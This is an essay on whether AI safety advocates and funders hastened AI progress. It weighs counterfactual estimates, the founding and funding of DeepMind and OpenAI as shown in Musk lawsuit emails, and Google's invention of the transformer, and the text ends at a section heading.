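# Did AI safety advocates speed up AI? The transformer, GPT, human feedback and the counterfactual dispute

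## What the claim says and what would count as acceleration

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, including causing human extinction. A few writers took up the subject around 2000. During the 2010s it grew into a field with research groups, donors and a large online following, much of it on the forum LessWrong and within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. People from this community helped to found, fund or staff three leading AI companies: DeepMind, which started in 2010 and which Google bought in 2014; OpenAI, which started in 2015 and released ChatGPT in November 2022; and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees started in 2021. Critics, many of them from the same community, say that these people brought forward the systems they feared. Defenders reply that others would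 soon have built most of the same technology anyway. Published estimates of the speedup range from days to years, partly because those arguing often have different people and different outcomes in mind.

### The charge from 2021 to 2026

In January 2021 the physicist Michael Nielsen asked on Twitter whether anything had yet clearly reduced the risk from AI. His impression, recorded in Issawiki's *Unintended consequences of AI safety advocacy argument against AI safety*, was that talking about the risk had increased it. Many of the most talented people he knew who were building artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do most intellectual work as well as people can) had become interested partly through safety arguments, often those of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Nielsen thought this had probably sped up progress and had done little to make the systems safe. He based this on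 people he knew, which nobody else can check, and he did not say how many months or years the effect amounted to. Alexander Berger, then a leader of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, later relayed a stronger claim on a podcast, that worry about AI had caused the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger did not endorse the claim, but he complained that effective altruists had hardly engaged with it.

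Two years later the charge came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, whom it might have embarrassed. On 3 February 2023 he wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer on AI as a threat to human survival, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". According to the post, which Smoking Robot (2023) reprints, Yudkowsky got many people in Altman's circle interested in AGI, helped DeepMind to raise money when few investors took the idea seriously, and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman witnessed the decision to start OpenAI first-hand, but he was not one of DeepMind's founders. He was also needling a man who had been publicly blaming him.

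The philosopher Émile Torres made the strongest version of the claim in 2024, in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. Torres held that no group had done more than the "doomers" to start the race towards AGI, and that without them there would probably be no race at all. The same article also makes a much weaker claim, that without a conference Yudkowsky co-founded, DeepMind might not have got off the ground, "or at least not when it did". If the conference's absence would only have delayed DeepMind by some months, the weaker claim would still hold but the stronger one would not. Torres documents who met whom and who paid for what, but says very little about what those people would otherwise have done or where the money would have gone.

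By 2025 the complaint covered technical research as well as persuasion. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argued that much research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend) speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities, even when the researchers mean well. In July 2026 the blogger henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, pointed to specific techniques that effective altruists had helped to invent, but conceded that all of it might have happened without them.

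The longest indictment of that year was *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), in which Richard Ngo, a former employee of DeepMind and OpenAI, traced the part that alignment researchers played in advancing AI at all three companies. He did not claim to know that this was bad for the world, because he thought nobody could calculate that reliably. He objected that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals should not hold great power. Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, replied that many of the historical cases seemed right to him but proved less than Ngo thought. He argued that almost any progress in making AI systems behave will also make them easier to sell, and that the benefits should be counted too. A person can therefore accept that alignment researchers sped up AI without blaming them for it.

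### Who is supposed to have done it

"AI safety people" covers at least four groups, and they could have hastened AI by quite different routes.

Public advocates such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom did not build the systems, so if they sped anything up, they did it by changing what other people chose to work on. The size of that effect depends on what those people would have done otherwise. A gifted mathematician adds to the field if they would have gone to a hedge fund without the advocates' influence, but not if they would have joined Google's AI laboratory anyway.

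Technical safety researchers, including Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, worked on methods that later made language models useful to the public. The rival explanation in this case is that ordinary engineers would have developed the same methods once they needed them.

Another group is safety-motivated founders, meaning those who, on evidence from the time, gave reducing the dangers of AI as a main reason for what they did. Salon reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote on LessWrong in 2011 that AGI was his "number 1 risk for this century". The remark proves that he was worried, but not that this worry was why he started a company. The same caution applies to the alarming things that Altman and Elon Musk said around the founding of OpenAI. The last group is funders, who supply money that another investor might have supplied. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested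 early in DeepMind and led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic, while describing AGI as by far the biggest risk of the century.

Some people belong to more than one group. Dario Amodei did safety research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, and Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Anyone adding up the groups' influence has to avoid counting these people twice.

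### How a language model becomes an assistant

Most of the dispute concerns language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers gather a huge amount of text from web pages, books and computer code, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of this text, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then measures the error, usually as minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The error is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Grammar, facts and some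 skill at programming all help with prediction, so the model acquires a good deal of each. Researchers call this stage pre-training. It has traditionally used most of the computing power, and nearly all large models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017.

Pre-training on web pages produces a model that continues text. Given a question, it may answer or it may produce more questions, because web pages often contain lists of questions. To turn the model into an assistant, engineers train it further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of material. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample requests and the model learns to predict those answers. Developers commonly add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements of the model's answers to adjust it. Supervised fine-tuning alone can produce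 a system that answers questions, so henryaj goes too far in writing that without RLHF a language model just parrots plausible words. A company must still build a chat interface for the model and decide to release it. A ChatGPT-like product can therefore be delayed by the lack of a strong pre-trained model, a good way to adapt it, or a company willing to release it.

### Counting in months

Acceleration in this dispute is best measured by how much earlier a specific outcome arrived than it would have in the counterfactual, the history in which some person, group or invention was absent. The choice of outcome matters because one act can shift different outcomes by different amounts. Suppose a company releases a chatbot six months before any rival could. The release brings the product forward by six months but doesn't make the underlying model arrive any earlier. It might bring AGI forward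 by more than six months, if it attracts a lot of investment, or by less.

Some safety researchers argue that a chatbot that comes a year early moves AGI forward by less than a year. They argue from the idea of a hardware overhang, a stock of cheap, unused computing power that allows sudden growth once someone decides to use it. A commenter under Ngo's post gave a careful version of the argument, saying that early work does bring each new ability sooner, but at a date when the world has fewer chips, so the following steps take longer. Ngo distrusts the argument because people have used it to excuse speeding up almost every ingredient of AI, each time assuming that some other ingredient would hold things back.

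For a first estimate, a simple product will do:

time gained = share of total progress contributed × length of the period × fraction nobody else would have supplied

In an invented example, the world needs 72 months to reach a chatbot of a certain quality, and one safety team contributes 15 percent of the progress. Other engineers would have supplied 60 percent of the team's contribution within the same period, so only the remaining 40 percent counts as acceleration. The time gained is 0.15 × 72 × 0.40, or about 4.3 months. It would be 1.1 months if others would have supplied 90 percent of the contribution, and 10.8 months if they would have supplied none of it.

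The product slightly understates the delay even in this case, because it assumes the missing work would be done at the pace of the whole field, and the field moves more slowly without the team. If *s* is the team's share of the work, *L* the length of the period in months and *u* the irreplaceable fraction of that share, the field without the team needs *L*/(1 − *su*) months at a steady pace. The delay is therefore *L* × *su*/(1 − *su*), here 4.6 months. The difference hardly matters for small contributions, but for a group that did half of the work and had no substitutes, the simple product gives a delay of 36 months and the corrected formula gives 72.

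Both versions assume that each team's work adds to progress in proportion to its size, which is sometimes false. If nobody can build the chatbot until someone makes one particular discovery, the delay without the team that made it is the wait for someone else to make it, so a team that did 2 percent of the total work might account for two years of acceleration. A team that did 30 percent might account for none, if the others would still have finished before the necessary chips were available. Neither version includes the rivals and investors whom the work attracts. Nobody can look up a "share of total progress" either, because any estimate depends on a prior decision about what counts as progress.

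### Someone else would have done it

The last term in the product is replaceability, meaning how much of the same work someone else would have done, and how soon. Marks gave an example in his exchange with Ngo: managers at an AI company can often reassign researchers who have no special interest in safety to alignment work that improves the product. Anyone who uses replaceability to lower their estimate of the harm must lower their estimate of the benefit by the same factor. Another commenter called it "a kind of accounting fraud" to treat the good effects of one's work as counterfactual and the bad ones as inevitable, as people usually do.

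Ngo's more interesting objection is that the "someone else" also depended on alignment researchers. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all had systems resembling ChatGPT in 2022, and people who described their work as alignment contributed heavily to each. Any one of these laboratories could truthfully say that another was close behind, but that reassurance does not hold if the whole alignment community is removed.

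An outcome is overdetermined when several independent causes would each have brought it about. For example, three laboratories might be about to release the same product, with the second and third a month behind the first. Removing the first would delay the product by a month, and removing either of the others would change nothing, so the individual effects add up to one month. But if a fourth laboratory would have released the product three years after the first, removing all three would delay it by three years.

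Individual effects can also add up to more than the total effect. If two founders start a company that brings a product forward by twelve months, and neither would have started it alone, then without either one of them the product would have come twelve months later. Each founder has a counterfactual effect of twelve months, which makes twenty-four in all, although the company gained only twelve. Both figures are correct, but they shouldn't be added because each measures the absence of a different founder. The Shapley value from game theory splits the credit at six months each, but losing either founder would still have delayed the product by twelve months.

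Every estimate has to specify who is missing from the alternative history and what else changes without them. The forum essay *the counterfactual quiet agi timeline* imagines a world in which Yudkowsky never talked to Bostrom, Altman or Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Its author complains that people who imagine such histories usually remove the acceleration but keep the concern for safety, as though the leading companies would have cared about safety anyway.

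### What evidence there is to go on

Nobody can test how the 2010s would have gone otherwise, but some evidence bears on these questions. Letters, talks and forum posts from the time are the best guide to motive, though people write to persuade investors and recruits. Inferring motives from events alone is even riskier. For example, Ngo at first cited Amodei's publication of the scaling laws as evidence that he was unwilling to hold anything back. These laws are formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and training computation. Ngo withdrew the claim after readers replied that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months, and one said they had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it.

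Rival work already under way is better evidence of replaceability than anyone's opinion, but only if the rival was independent, and often it was not. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and pressed his new colleagues to build large language models, so we cannot simply assume that DeepMind would have pursued the same programme without OpenAI.

Experimenters can also measure the gap between two methods directly. If a new method does as well as the old one with a tenth of the computation, and the computation that developers use doubles every six months, the old method would reach the same performance in about 20 months, since a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings. Even if the measurement is accurate, the conversion into months may be poor, because it assumes that spending would have grown just as fast on the worse method and that nobody would have improved it.

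Participants know things that were never written down, but most of them have a reputation at stake. Their accounts are also incomplete, because decisions to hold back work leave little record. Jan Kulveit, a researcher with a group in Prague, recalled in a comment on Ngo's post that in early 2023 his colleagues had discussed giving language models a scratchpad to reason on, judged that publishing the idea would speed up AI, and wrote nothing. A fair estimate of acceleration would subtract the effect of such cases, though that effect also shrinks if others would have published the same ideas anyway. A researcher from OpenAI, who had earlier urged the open-source group EleutherAI not to publicise a similar technique, now doubts that keeping quiet made any difference.

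Ngo would like his community to treat appeals to hard-to-judge counterfactuals as rationalisation unless the speaker has shown unusual integrity. One reader replied that there is no good alternative to reasoning about such counterfactuals as honestly as one can. Ngo's proposal has some merit as a rule for deciding whom to trust with power, but it cannot settle the historical question, because "safety researchers sped up AI" is itself a claim about what would have happened without them.

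## How safety concerns helped DeepMind and OpenAI get started

The case against AI safety advocates begins with DeepMind and OpenAI. OpenAI's founding is much better documented, because Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company made years of its founders' private emails public. The evidence on DeepMind is mostly journalists' reconstructions, plus a short correction from one investor.

### DeepMind's first money

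Shane Legg was writing about superintelligent machines before he co-founded DeepMind. He did his doctorate in Lugano under Marcus Hutter, a theorist of ideally intelligent agents, and finished his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008. According to Wikipedia's *Shane Legg*, he also won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, so Legg had an early tie to Yudkowsky's circle. Legg met Demis Hassabis at the Gatsby Unit, a neuroscience centre at University College London, and in 2010 they started DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman.

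"AI safety" is a slightly misleading name for that circle at the time. From 2000 to 2006, the Singularity Institute's official purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. Yudkowsky himself first wanted to hasten "the singularity", the moment when machines overtake human intelligence, as Hagey (2025) reports in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*. The circle included both people who wanted superintelligence and people who feared it, and Yudkowsky moved from the first group to the second. This complicates the claim that worry about AI got DeepMind started, because the enthusiasts might well have held much the same conferences without that worry, funded by the same rich man.

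The rich man was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, who funded the Singularity Summit, Yudkowsky's annual conference. According to LittleSis, a database of ties between powerful people, Hassabis met Thiel there and secured his backing. LittleSis is a weak source, but Hagey agrees that Yudkowsky helped to connect the company with Thiel. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023), which draws on The New York Times, adds that Hassabis went to a party at Thiel's house planning to impress him with chess. He told Thiel that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces have the same nominal value. Thiel later made the first major investment in DeepMind.

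There is good evidence that Yudkowsky influenced Thiel's investment, but not that Thiel invested because he was worried about AI safety. Thiel did give money to people who were worried. Timelines Wiki lists him and Jaan Tallinn as key funders of the early AI safety organisations, and 2015 appears to be the last year in which he gave. But Hagey also describes Thiel's long-standing complaint that technology had stagnated, which would be reason enough to back an ambitious AI company.

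Tallinn's case is almost the reverse, since his fear of AGI is on record but his part in DeepMind was small. He objected to a forum post titled *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, writing that he had taken no part in the first round. His investment fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company. The post was then corrected. Tallinn gave no reason for the investment in that exchange. He may have wanted some influence over a company he considered dangerous, but a 1 percent stake gives little influence, and DeepMind already had backers by the second round.

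Of these contributions, only Thiel's early cheque might have been hard to replace. Altman, in his 2023 post about Yudkowsky, recalled that few investors took AGI seriously when DeepMind was raising money. If he was right, the founders had few other places to go in 2010. The shortage did not last, and Google bought DeepMind in 2014. *The Scouts* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention, says DeepMind persuaded Google to buy it by demonstrating a program that taught itself Atari games. Without Thiel, Legg and Hassabis might have started later, started smaller, or gone to work for Google directly. A delay of one to three years for DeepMind as a company seems a fair guess, since after about 2013 a very rich buyer was looking for people like them.

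### What the games did for language models

Delaying DeepMind would not necessarily have delayed ChatGPT. DeepMind became known for reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a score and adjusts itself so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The company applied this to Atari games and then to Go, where its system beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Little of that work went directly into language models, because pre-training did not use reinforcement learning. The transformer came from translation research elsewhere in Google. Hassabis recognised its significance "later than he should have", according to tianpan.co (2026), a blog that summarises Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him.

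Reinforcement learning did carry over to language models. RLHF includes a stage of it, and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tested the method on Atari games and simulated robots in 2017. But DeepMind also employed some of the most gifted people in the field for years and had many of them work on games. If some of them would otherwise have worked on language, the company may have slowed language models down a little. Anyone who accuses DeepMind's founders and funders of speeding up AI should subtract that possible delay.

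DeepMind had its larger effect by causing alarm. Once Google owned the leading laboratory that openly aimed at AGI, Musk feared it and Altman organised OpenAI to compete with it. If OpenAI changed the pace of AI, the people who helped start DeepMind are partly responsible for that change.

### From *Superintelligence* to the launch of OpenAI

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argues that people could permanently lose control to a machine far more intelligent than they are, and that they must work out how to control such a machine before it exists. Bostrom told The Last Invention that academia had ignored the subject completely until then. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thought that people who worried about AI were hardly speaking to AI researchers, whom they considered reckless, while the researchers feared for their funding. In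 January 2015 he brought both groups to a beach hotel in Puerto Rico for three days, without reporters. DeepMind's founders came, as did Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's leading scientist, and the well-known researchers Stuart Russell and Rich Sutton. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Musk were there too. At the end Musk promised $10 million for research on making AI safe.

The conference's role in OpenAI's founding can be overstated. Musk and Sutskever attended and helped launch the company eleven months later, but Altman, who proposed the company, did not attend. Musk's $10 million was for safety research. Tegmark wanted to make peace between the camps, and a follow-up meeting at Asilomar in 2017 produced a list of principles, including that AI teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Altman signed the list. By then OpenAI had existed for a year, and Musk had spent much of that year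 urging its staff to beat DeepMind.

The evidence of influence is stronger for the book than for the conference. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of the emails by the LessWrong user habryka, states that Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence* and that each met Bostrom at least once in 2015. Altman also published essays about AGI on his blog that year. The commenter was replying to someone who had concluded from other leaked emails that people in such positions never rationally discuss how their plans are meant to work and are all "flying by the seat of their pants". The commenter called this overstated and said that OpenAI's founders had held long, reflective discussions. In the emails, Altman went from voicing the worry to proposing a plan within a month.

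The emails are public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of betraying its charitable mission (Fortune, 2026). The trial opened in Oakland in April 2026. On 18 May the jury found that he had filed too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court therefore never ruled on what the founders had promised or on their motives. The exhibits are still the best evidence available, though opposing lawyers chose them.

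The first email in the collection is from Altman to Musk, on the evening of 25 May 2015. Altman had considered whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI and decided "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he ran, begin a "Manhattan Project for AI" and recruit many of the fifty best researchers. Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation. On 24 June Altman proposed a group of seven to ten people, with a board made up of himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Safety was to be "a first-class requirement". Musk agreed to everything the same day.

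Altman's opening argument assumed that someone would build AGI, which left only the question of who. If so, a new laboratory could not do much harm by hurrying, since Google would have built AGI anyway. But if the assumption was wrong, the argument gave worried people a reason to contribute to the effort they were worried about. Nobody in the published emails of 2015 seems to have tested the assumption. In the June plan, Altman even proposed holding back a letter calling for regulation until the laboratory was under way.

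The founders tried to build some caution into OpenAI's structure. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists an email of October 2015 in which Altman proposed a safety board, with himself and Musk as its first members, as a "second key" for the release of anything dangerous. In November, Altman wanted bylaws requiring the directors to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk, explaining why he would take time from SpaceX and Tesla for the project, wrote that if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief". This is strong evidence of his motive, because he wrote it privately, before there was a company to defend. The founders announced OpenAI on 11 December.

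### Fear of Google and fear of machines

Musk testified that he started OpenAI because Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had called him a "specieist" for putting the survival of humans above that of AI. He added that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. The quarrel probably happened roughly as Musk described, since several accounts of it exist, but it explains less about OpenAI's founding than he claimed. His biographer Walter Isaacson dates it to 2013. If that is correct, Musk founded nothing in response for two years, until Altman wrote to him.

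A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* doubts that Page mattered much. He argues that people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing and believe they can do it better than anyone else, so Musk would have found some other fault in whoever was ahead. If that is right, he adds, we should expect such people to give little sincere thought to joining and improving someone else's project. Another commenter replied that events were so finely balanced that a slightly clearer conversation between Musk and Page might have prevented what followed. The first view fits the later emails better, because by then Musk was as suspicious of Hassabis as of Page, even though Hassabis had come to Puerto Rico to discuss safety.

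Musk wrote mostly about who would control AI. He proposed calling the laboratory "Freemind", in contrast to what he saw as DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In February 2016 he told Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news. By September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever were using the same argument against Musk. They wrote to him that OpenAI existed to prevent an AGI dictatorship, so it was a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become the dictator.

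Concentrated power is a real danger of advanced AI, and a person who acts against it is safety-motivated in the sense used here. Bostrom's main worry, that nobody will be able to control a superintelligent machine, is a reason to slow down, but the fear that the wrong person will control it is a reason to build it first. OpenAI's founders had both fears, and the second determined how fast they tried to move. Musk wanted "a high sense of urgency" and something impressive within six to nine months, and at the end of 2016 he complained that the nonprofit form had made people less urgent than they should be.

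In January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Hassabis warned Musk that giving away AI research would not solve the safety problem and was "actually very dangerous". He linked to an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex that made the case. Hassabis had an obvious interest in discouraging a competitor, but Sutskever did not dispute the danger. In private, the founders already regarded openness as temporary. Sutskever told his colleagues that OpenAI should become less open as AGI came nearer, and Musk replied "Yup". Sutskever thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment.

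Musk himself acknowledged that OpenAI could backfire. In April 2016 he asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, for an early unit of a new supercomputer, and described OpenAI's goal as "developing safe AGI (and hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions)". Huang promised him one of the first units.

### Where the researchers would have gone

The emails about pay are probably the most useful for the counterfactual dispute. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers". OpenAI had offered its founding team $175,000 a year. The day after the launch, it raised everyone's salary by $100,000 and asked them to promise to ignore other offers. In February 2016, Brockman sent Musk a list of what rivals were paying. DeepMind had offered John Schulman $250,000. Facebook had verbally offered another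 founder, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year. Google was paying Ian Goodfellow, whom OpenAI hoped to hire, $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock.

So OpenAI's mission was worth a lot of money in recruiting. Altman reported that his recruits were telling each other that DeepMind's offers did not have "do the right thing" on their side. At least one had turned down an offer of several times his new salary. An ordinary start-up with the same budget could hardly have hired this group in 2015.

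The same list shows that these people would have worked on AI in any case, at Google, Facebook or DeepMind. Any effect OpenAI had on the pace of AI in its first years must therefore have come from what they did differently once they were together, or from how rivals responded. In 2016 rivals responded mainly by offering higher pay. OpenAI's choice of projects mattered more, but only later. The achievement named in its tax return for 2017 was a program that beat the best human players at a restricted version of the video game Dota 2, the kind of work DeepMind was already doing.

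### Who paid for OpenAI

Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion to avoid sounding hopeless compared with Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever others didn't give. The nonprofit raised far less than that. OpenAI says it received under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from other donors. The figures below come from the trial exhibits, Microsoft's draft terms in *OpenAI Email Archives*, Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* and, for 2018, The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026).

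| Source of funds | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's gifts | $15.4 million | 2016 |
| Musk's gifts | $16 million | 2017 |
| Total revenue in OpenAI's tax return | about $13 million | 2016 |
| Total revenue in OpenAI's tax return | about $33 million | 2017 |
| Discount on computing in Microsoft's draft terms | $50 million | three years from September 2016 |
| Open Philanthropy's grant | $30 million | three yearly payments of $10 million, agreed in 2017 |
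| Money raised, against a target of $100 million | just under $50 million | 2018 |

Musk's gifts for 2016 exceed OpenAI's whole revenue for that year, probably because some of the money first went through YC Org, a separate charity. Musk and OpenAI also disagree about his share of the early funding. Musk claims he gave at least $38 million, or about 60 percent, according to Legal Reader, citing The Guardian. By OpenAI's totals, he gave about a third. Musk's figures imply total early funding of about $63 million, but his $38 million and Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant already add up to more than that, so his percentage can only be right for a period that ended before the last of the grant arrived.

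Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI is the clearest case of organised effective altruist money going into a company that built frontier AI. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership in which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. OpenAI's staff reviewed the published reasons for the grant before they went up, so those reasons deserve a little caution, but they do explain why a funder worried about AI would pay for a seat on OpenAI's board.

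The grant was large relative to the rest of OpenAI's budget. One payment of $10 million equals about 30 percent of OpenAI's revenue in 2017, and the full $30 million is a little over a fifth of everything the nonprofit ever raised. The timing made the grant more important. In August 2017 Musk's financial adviser withheld his usual quarterly gift of $5 million, and Musk told him to keep withholding it. Altman testified that OpenAI was running "on a shoestring", with very little cash. Other donors, including LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Gabe Newell of the games company Valve, might have filled the gap, but they did not fill the much larger one in 2018, when OpenAI raised half of what it wanted.

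It is hard to say whether the grant sped anything up. By the summer of 2017 Brockman and Sutskever were already negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company, because they expected the data centre alone to cost more than $100 million. With less money, OpenAI might have shrunk, or it might equally have gone sooner to investors, who brought in far more than donors ever did. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk, told him that, according to Altman, the for-profit plan had "irked" Karnofsky, who might have offered a larger sum if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. Zilis was relaying Altman's account of Karnofsky's views, but if it is accurate, the safety funder may have been willing to fund the slower version of the company. OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested its first billion dollars that year, more than thirty times Open Philanthropy's grant.

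### Whether someone else would have founded them

The usual defence is that ambition, talent and falling hardware costs would have produced such laboratories anyway, and a good deal of evidence supports it. Google and Facebook both had large AI groups by 2015 without any prompting from Bostrom. Altman also had a reason to pursue AI that was unrelated to safety. According to Hagey, Thiel's complaints about stagnation had turned Altman towards "hard tech" at Y Combinator, including AI, and the two men discussed DeepMind's progress. Suppliers were keen too, and in 2016 Amazon and Microsoft were both negotiating to provide OpenAI with computing power in return for publicity. Microsoft wrote in its draft terms that the purpose was to speed up deep learning on its own cloud service.

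The part about hardware is weaker than it sounds. Cheaper chips let more people run experiments, but they also made it worthwhile to run very large ones. According to an email among the OpenAI papers, a big cluster once helped only with running many experiments side by side, which was not a great advantage, so a university laboratory could compete with Google. Size becomes decisive when a cluster can speed up one big experiment, and the email attributes 95 percent of progress to that ability. OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 how much computing power AGI would take. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) notes that this was the one thing on which Musk and Altman agreed at the trial. As hardware improved, a serious independent laboratory became more expensive to run, and few investors in the mid-2010s would, for ordinary commercial reasons, put huge sums into a company with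 no product and no agreed way of making one.

Industrial AI research would have happened without safety advocates, because several rich companies were already paying for it. The same is less clear of well-funded laboratories whose declared aim was AGI. By 2016 the two leading ones were DeepMind and OpenAI, and both had founders who had encountered Yudkowsky's or Bostrom's ideas. Two cases are too few to prove that such laboratories depended on those ideas, but they count against the view that the laboratories were appearing independently of them.

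The evidence suggests that safety advocates sped up AI only modestly through DeepMind. Legg's reasons for starting the company are uncertain, and Hassabis seems to have wanted to build AGI for its own sake. Without Yudkowsky's network, DeepMind would probably have started a year or more later. Google would have had a strong AI group without DeepMind, whose direct contribution to language models was small for most of the decade. The main way DeepMind could have hastened ChatGPT was by prompting the founding of OpenAI.

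The critics' case is considerably stronger for OpenAI. Without Musk's fear of Google, OpenAI would not have been promised $1 billion, and without the mission, Altman would have struggled to hire Sutskever and the others away from better-paid jobs. Altman might still have founded an AI company, perhaps a few years later and with investors from the beginning, but he would have been much less likely to gather the same people in 2015. How much this sped up AI depends almost entirely on what OpenAI then did with language models, because in its first two years it was small, with 52 employees in 2016 and 99 in 2017, and worked on many things at once.

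At the time, OpenAI's own backers did not think it was speeding anything up. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, wrote to Musk that OpenAI was burning cash and could not reach the scale needed to compete with Google. He warned that continuing to publish its research might make things worse, since Google could copy any advance and use it at scale. The next month Zilis told Musk that a good future was very unlikely unless someone slowed Hassabis down. Musk doubted that he could. He left the board that February. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee who attended Musk's farewell meeting with the staff, testified that Musk wanted to go his own way to move faster, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Some of the questions at the meeting came from the safety team.

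In December 2018 Musk said that unless OpenAI's execution and resources changed dramatically, its chance of mattering next to Google was "0%. Not 1%." Six months earlier, a few OpenAI researchers had published the first GPT model, built on the transformer, a design that Google had made public.

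## Who invented the transformer and why

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues presented the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) as a faster and better way to translate between languages. All eight authors did the work at Google. The case that AI safety advocates sped up AI would be much stronger if one of the eight had been trying to make AI safe, or if a safety donor had paid for the project.

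### From search questions to translation

A note on the paper's first page describes who did what, though it also states that all eight contributed equally and are listed in random order. It credits Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to replace recurrent networks with self-attention. Uszkoreit, the son of a computational linguist, had been an intern in Google's translation group. In 2012 he joined a team trying to answer users' questions directly on the search page. Google's managers cared about that team because they feared that Siri, the voice assistant Apple had just announced, would take away search traffic.

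The best tool for language in those years was the recurrent network, usually an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a text one step at a time and carries a summary forward. These networks handled long passages poorly, and Uszkoreit later described the fixes of the time as "basically Band-Aids". Around 2014 he began to work out self-attention, in which each position in a text draws information directly from all the others. He expected it to suit the new chips, which do many calculations at once. His father doubted it. In 2016 he and three colleagues published a small version that handled only short pieces of text, but the colleagues then preferred to use it in Google's products, including search.

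Uszkoreit found new collaborators partly over lunch. Illia Polosukhin, who also worked on answering search questions, complained to him in 2016 that answers had to be inexpensive to produce and arrive within milliseconds, and Uszkoreit suggested self-attention. Ashish Vaswani, who had a doctorate in machine translation and worked at Google Brain, the company's deep learning group, wanted a big project and joined them. The three wrote a design document whose title referred to self-attention for "various tasks", so they had more than translation in mind from the start. Vaswani and Polosukhin built the first models. Polosukhin left early in 2017 to start a company.

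Niki Parmar designed and tuned many variants, and Llion Jones wrote the first code base. Łukasz Kaiser and his undergraduate intern, Aidan Gomez, merged their own project into the effort and wrote much of the software that replaced Jones's. At this point the model translated only about as well as an LSTM.

Noam Shazeer, who had worked at Google since 2000, then overheard some of the group talking about self-attention as he walked down a corridor. He found recurrent networks "irritating" and liked the idea of getting rid of them, so he wrote his own version of the code. The contribution note credits him with the scaled attention scores, multiple attention heads and position signals. Uszkoreit later said that ideas like self-attention need very careful implementation, often by a few experienced "magicians", before they show any sign of working. The group spent the last weeks removing parts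 one by one to see which helped, and submitted the paper about two minutes before a conference deadline in May.

Shazeer's part makes the invention look more accidental than the history of the idea alone would suggest. Uszkoreit had been thinking about self-attention for about three years, but his group had nothing better than an LSTM until Shazeer, an unusually skilled engineer, happened to walk past and got involved.

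### Queries, keys and values

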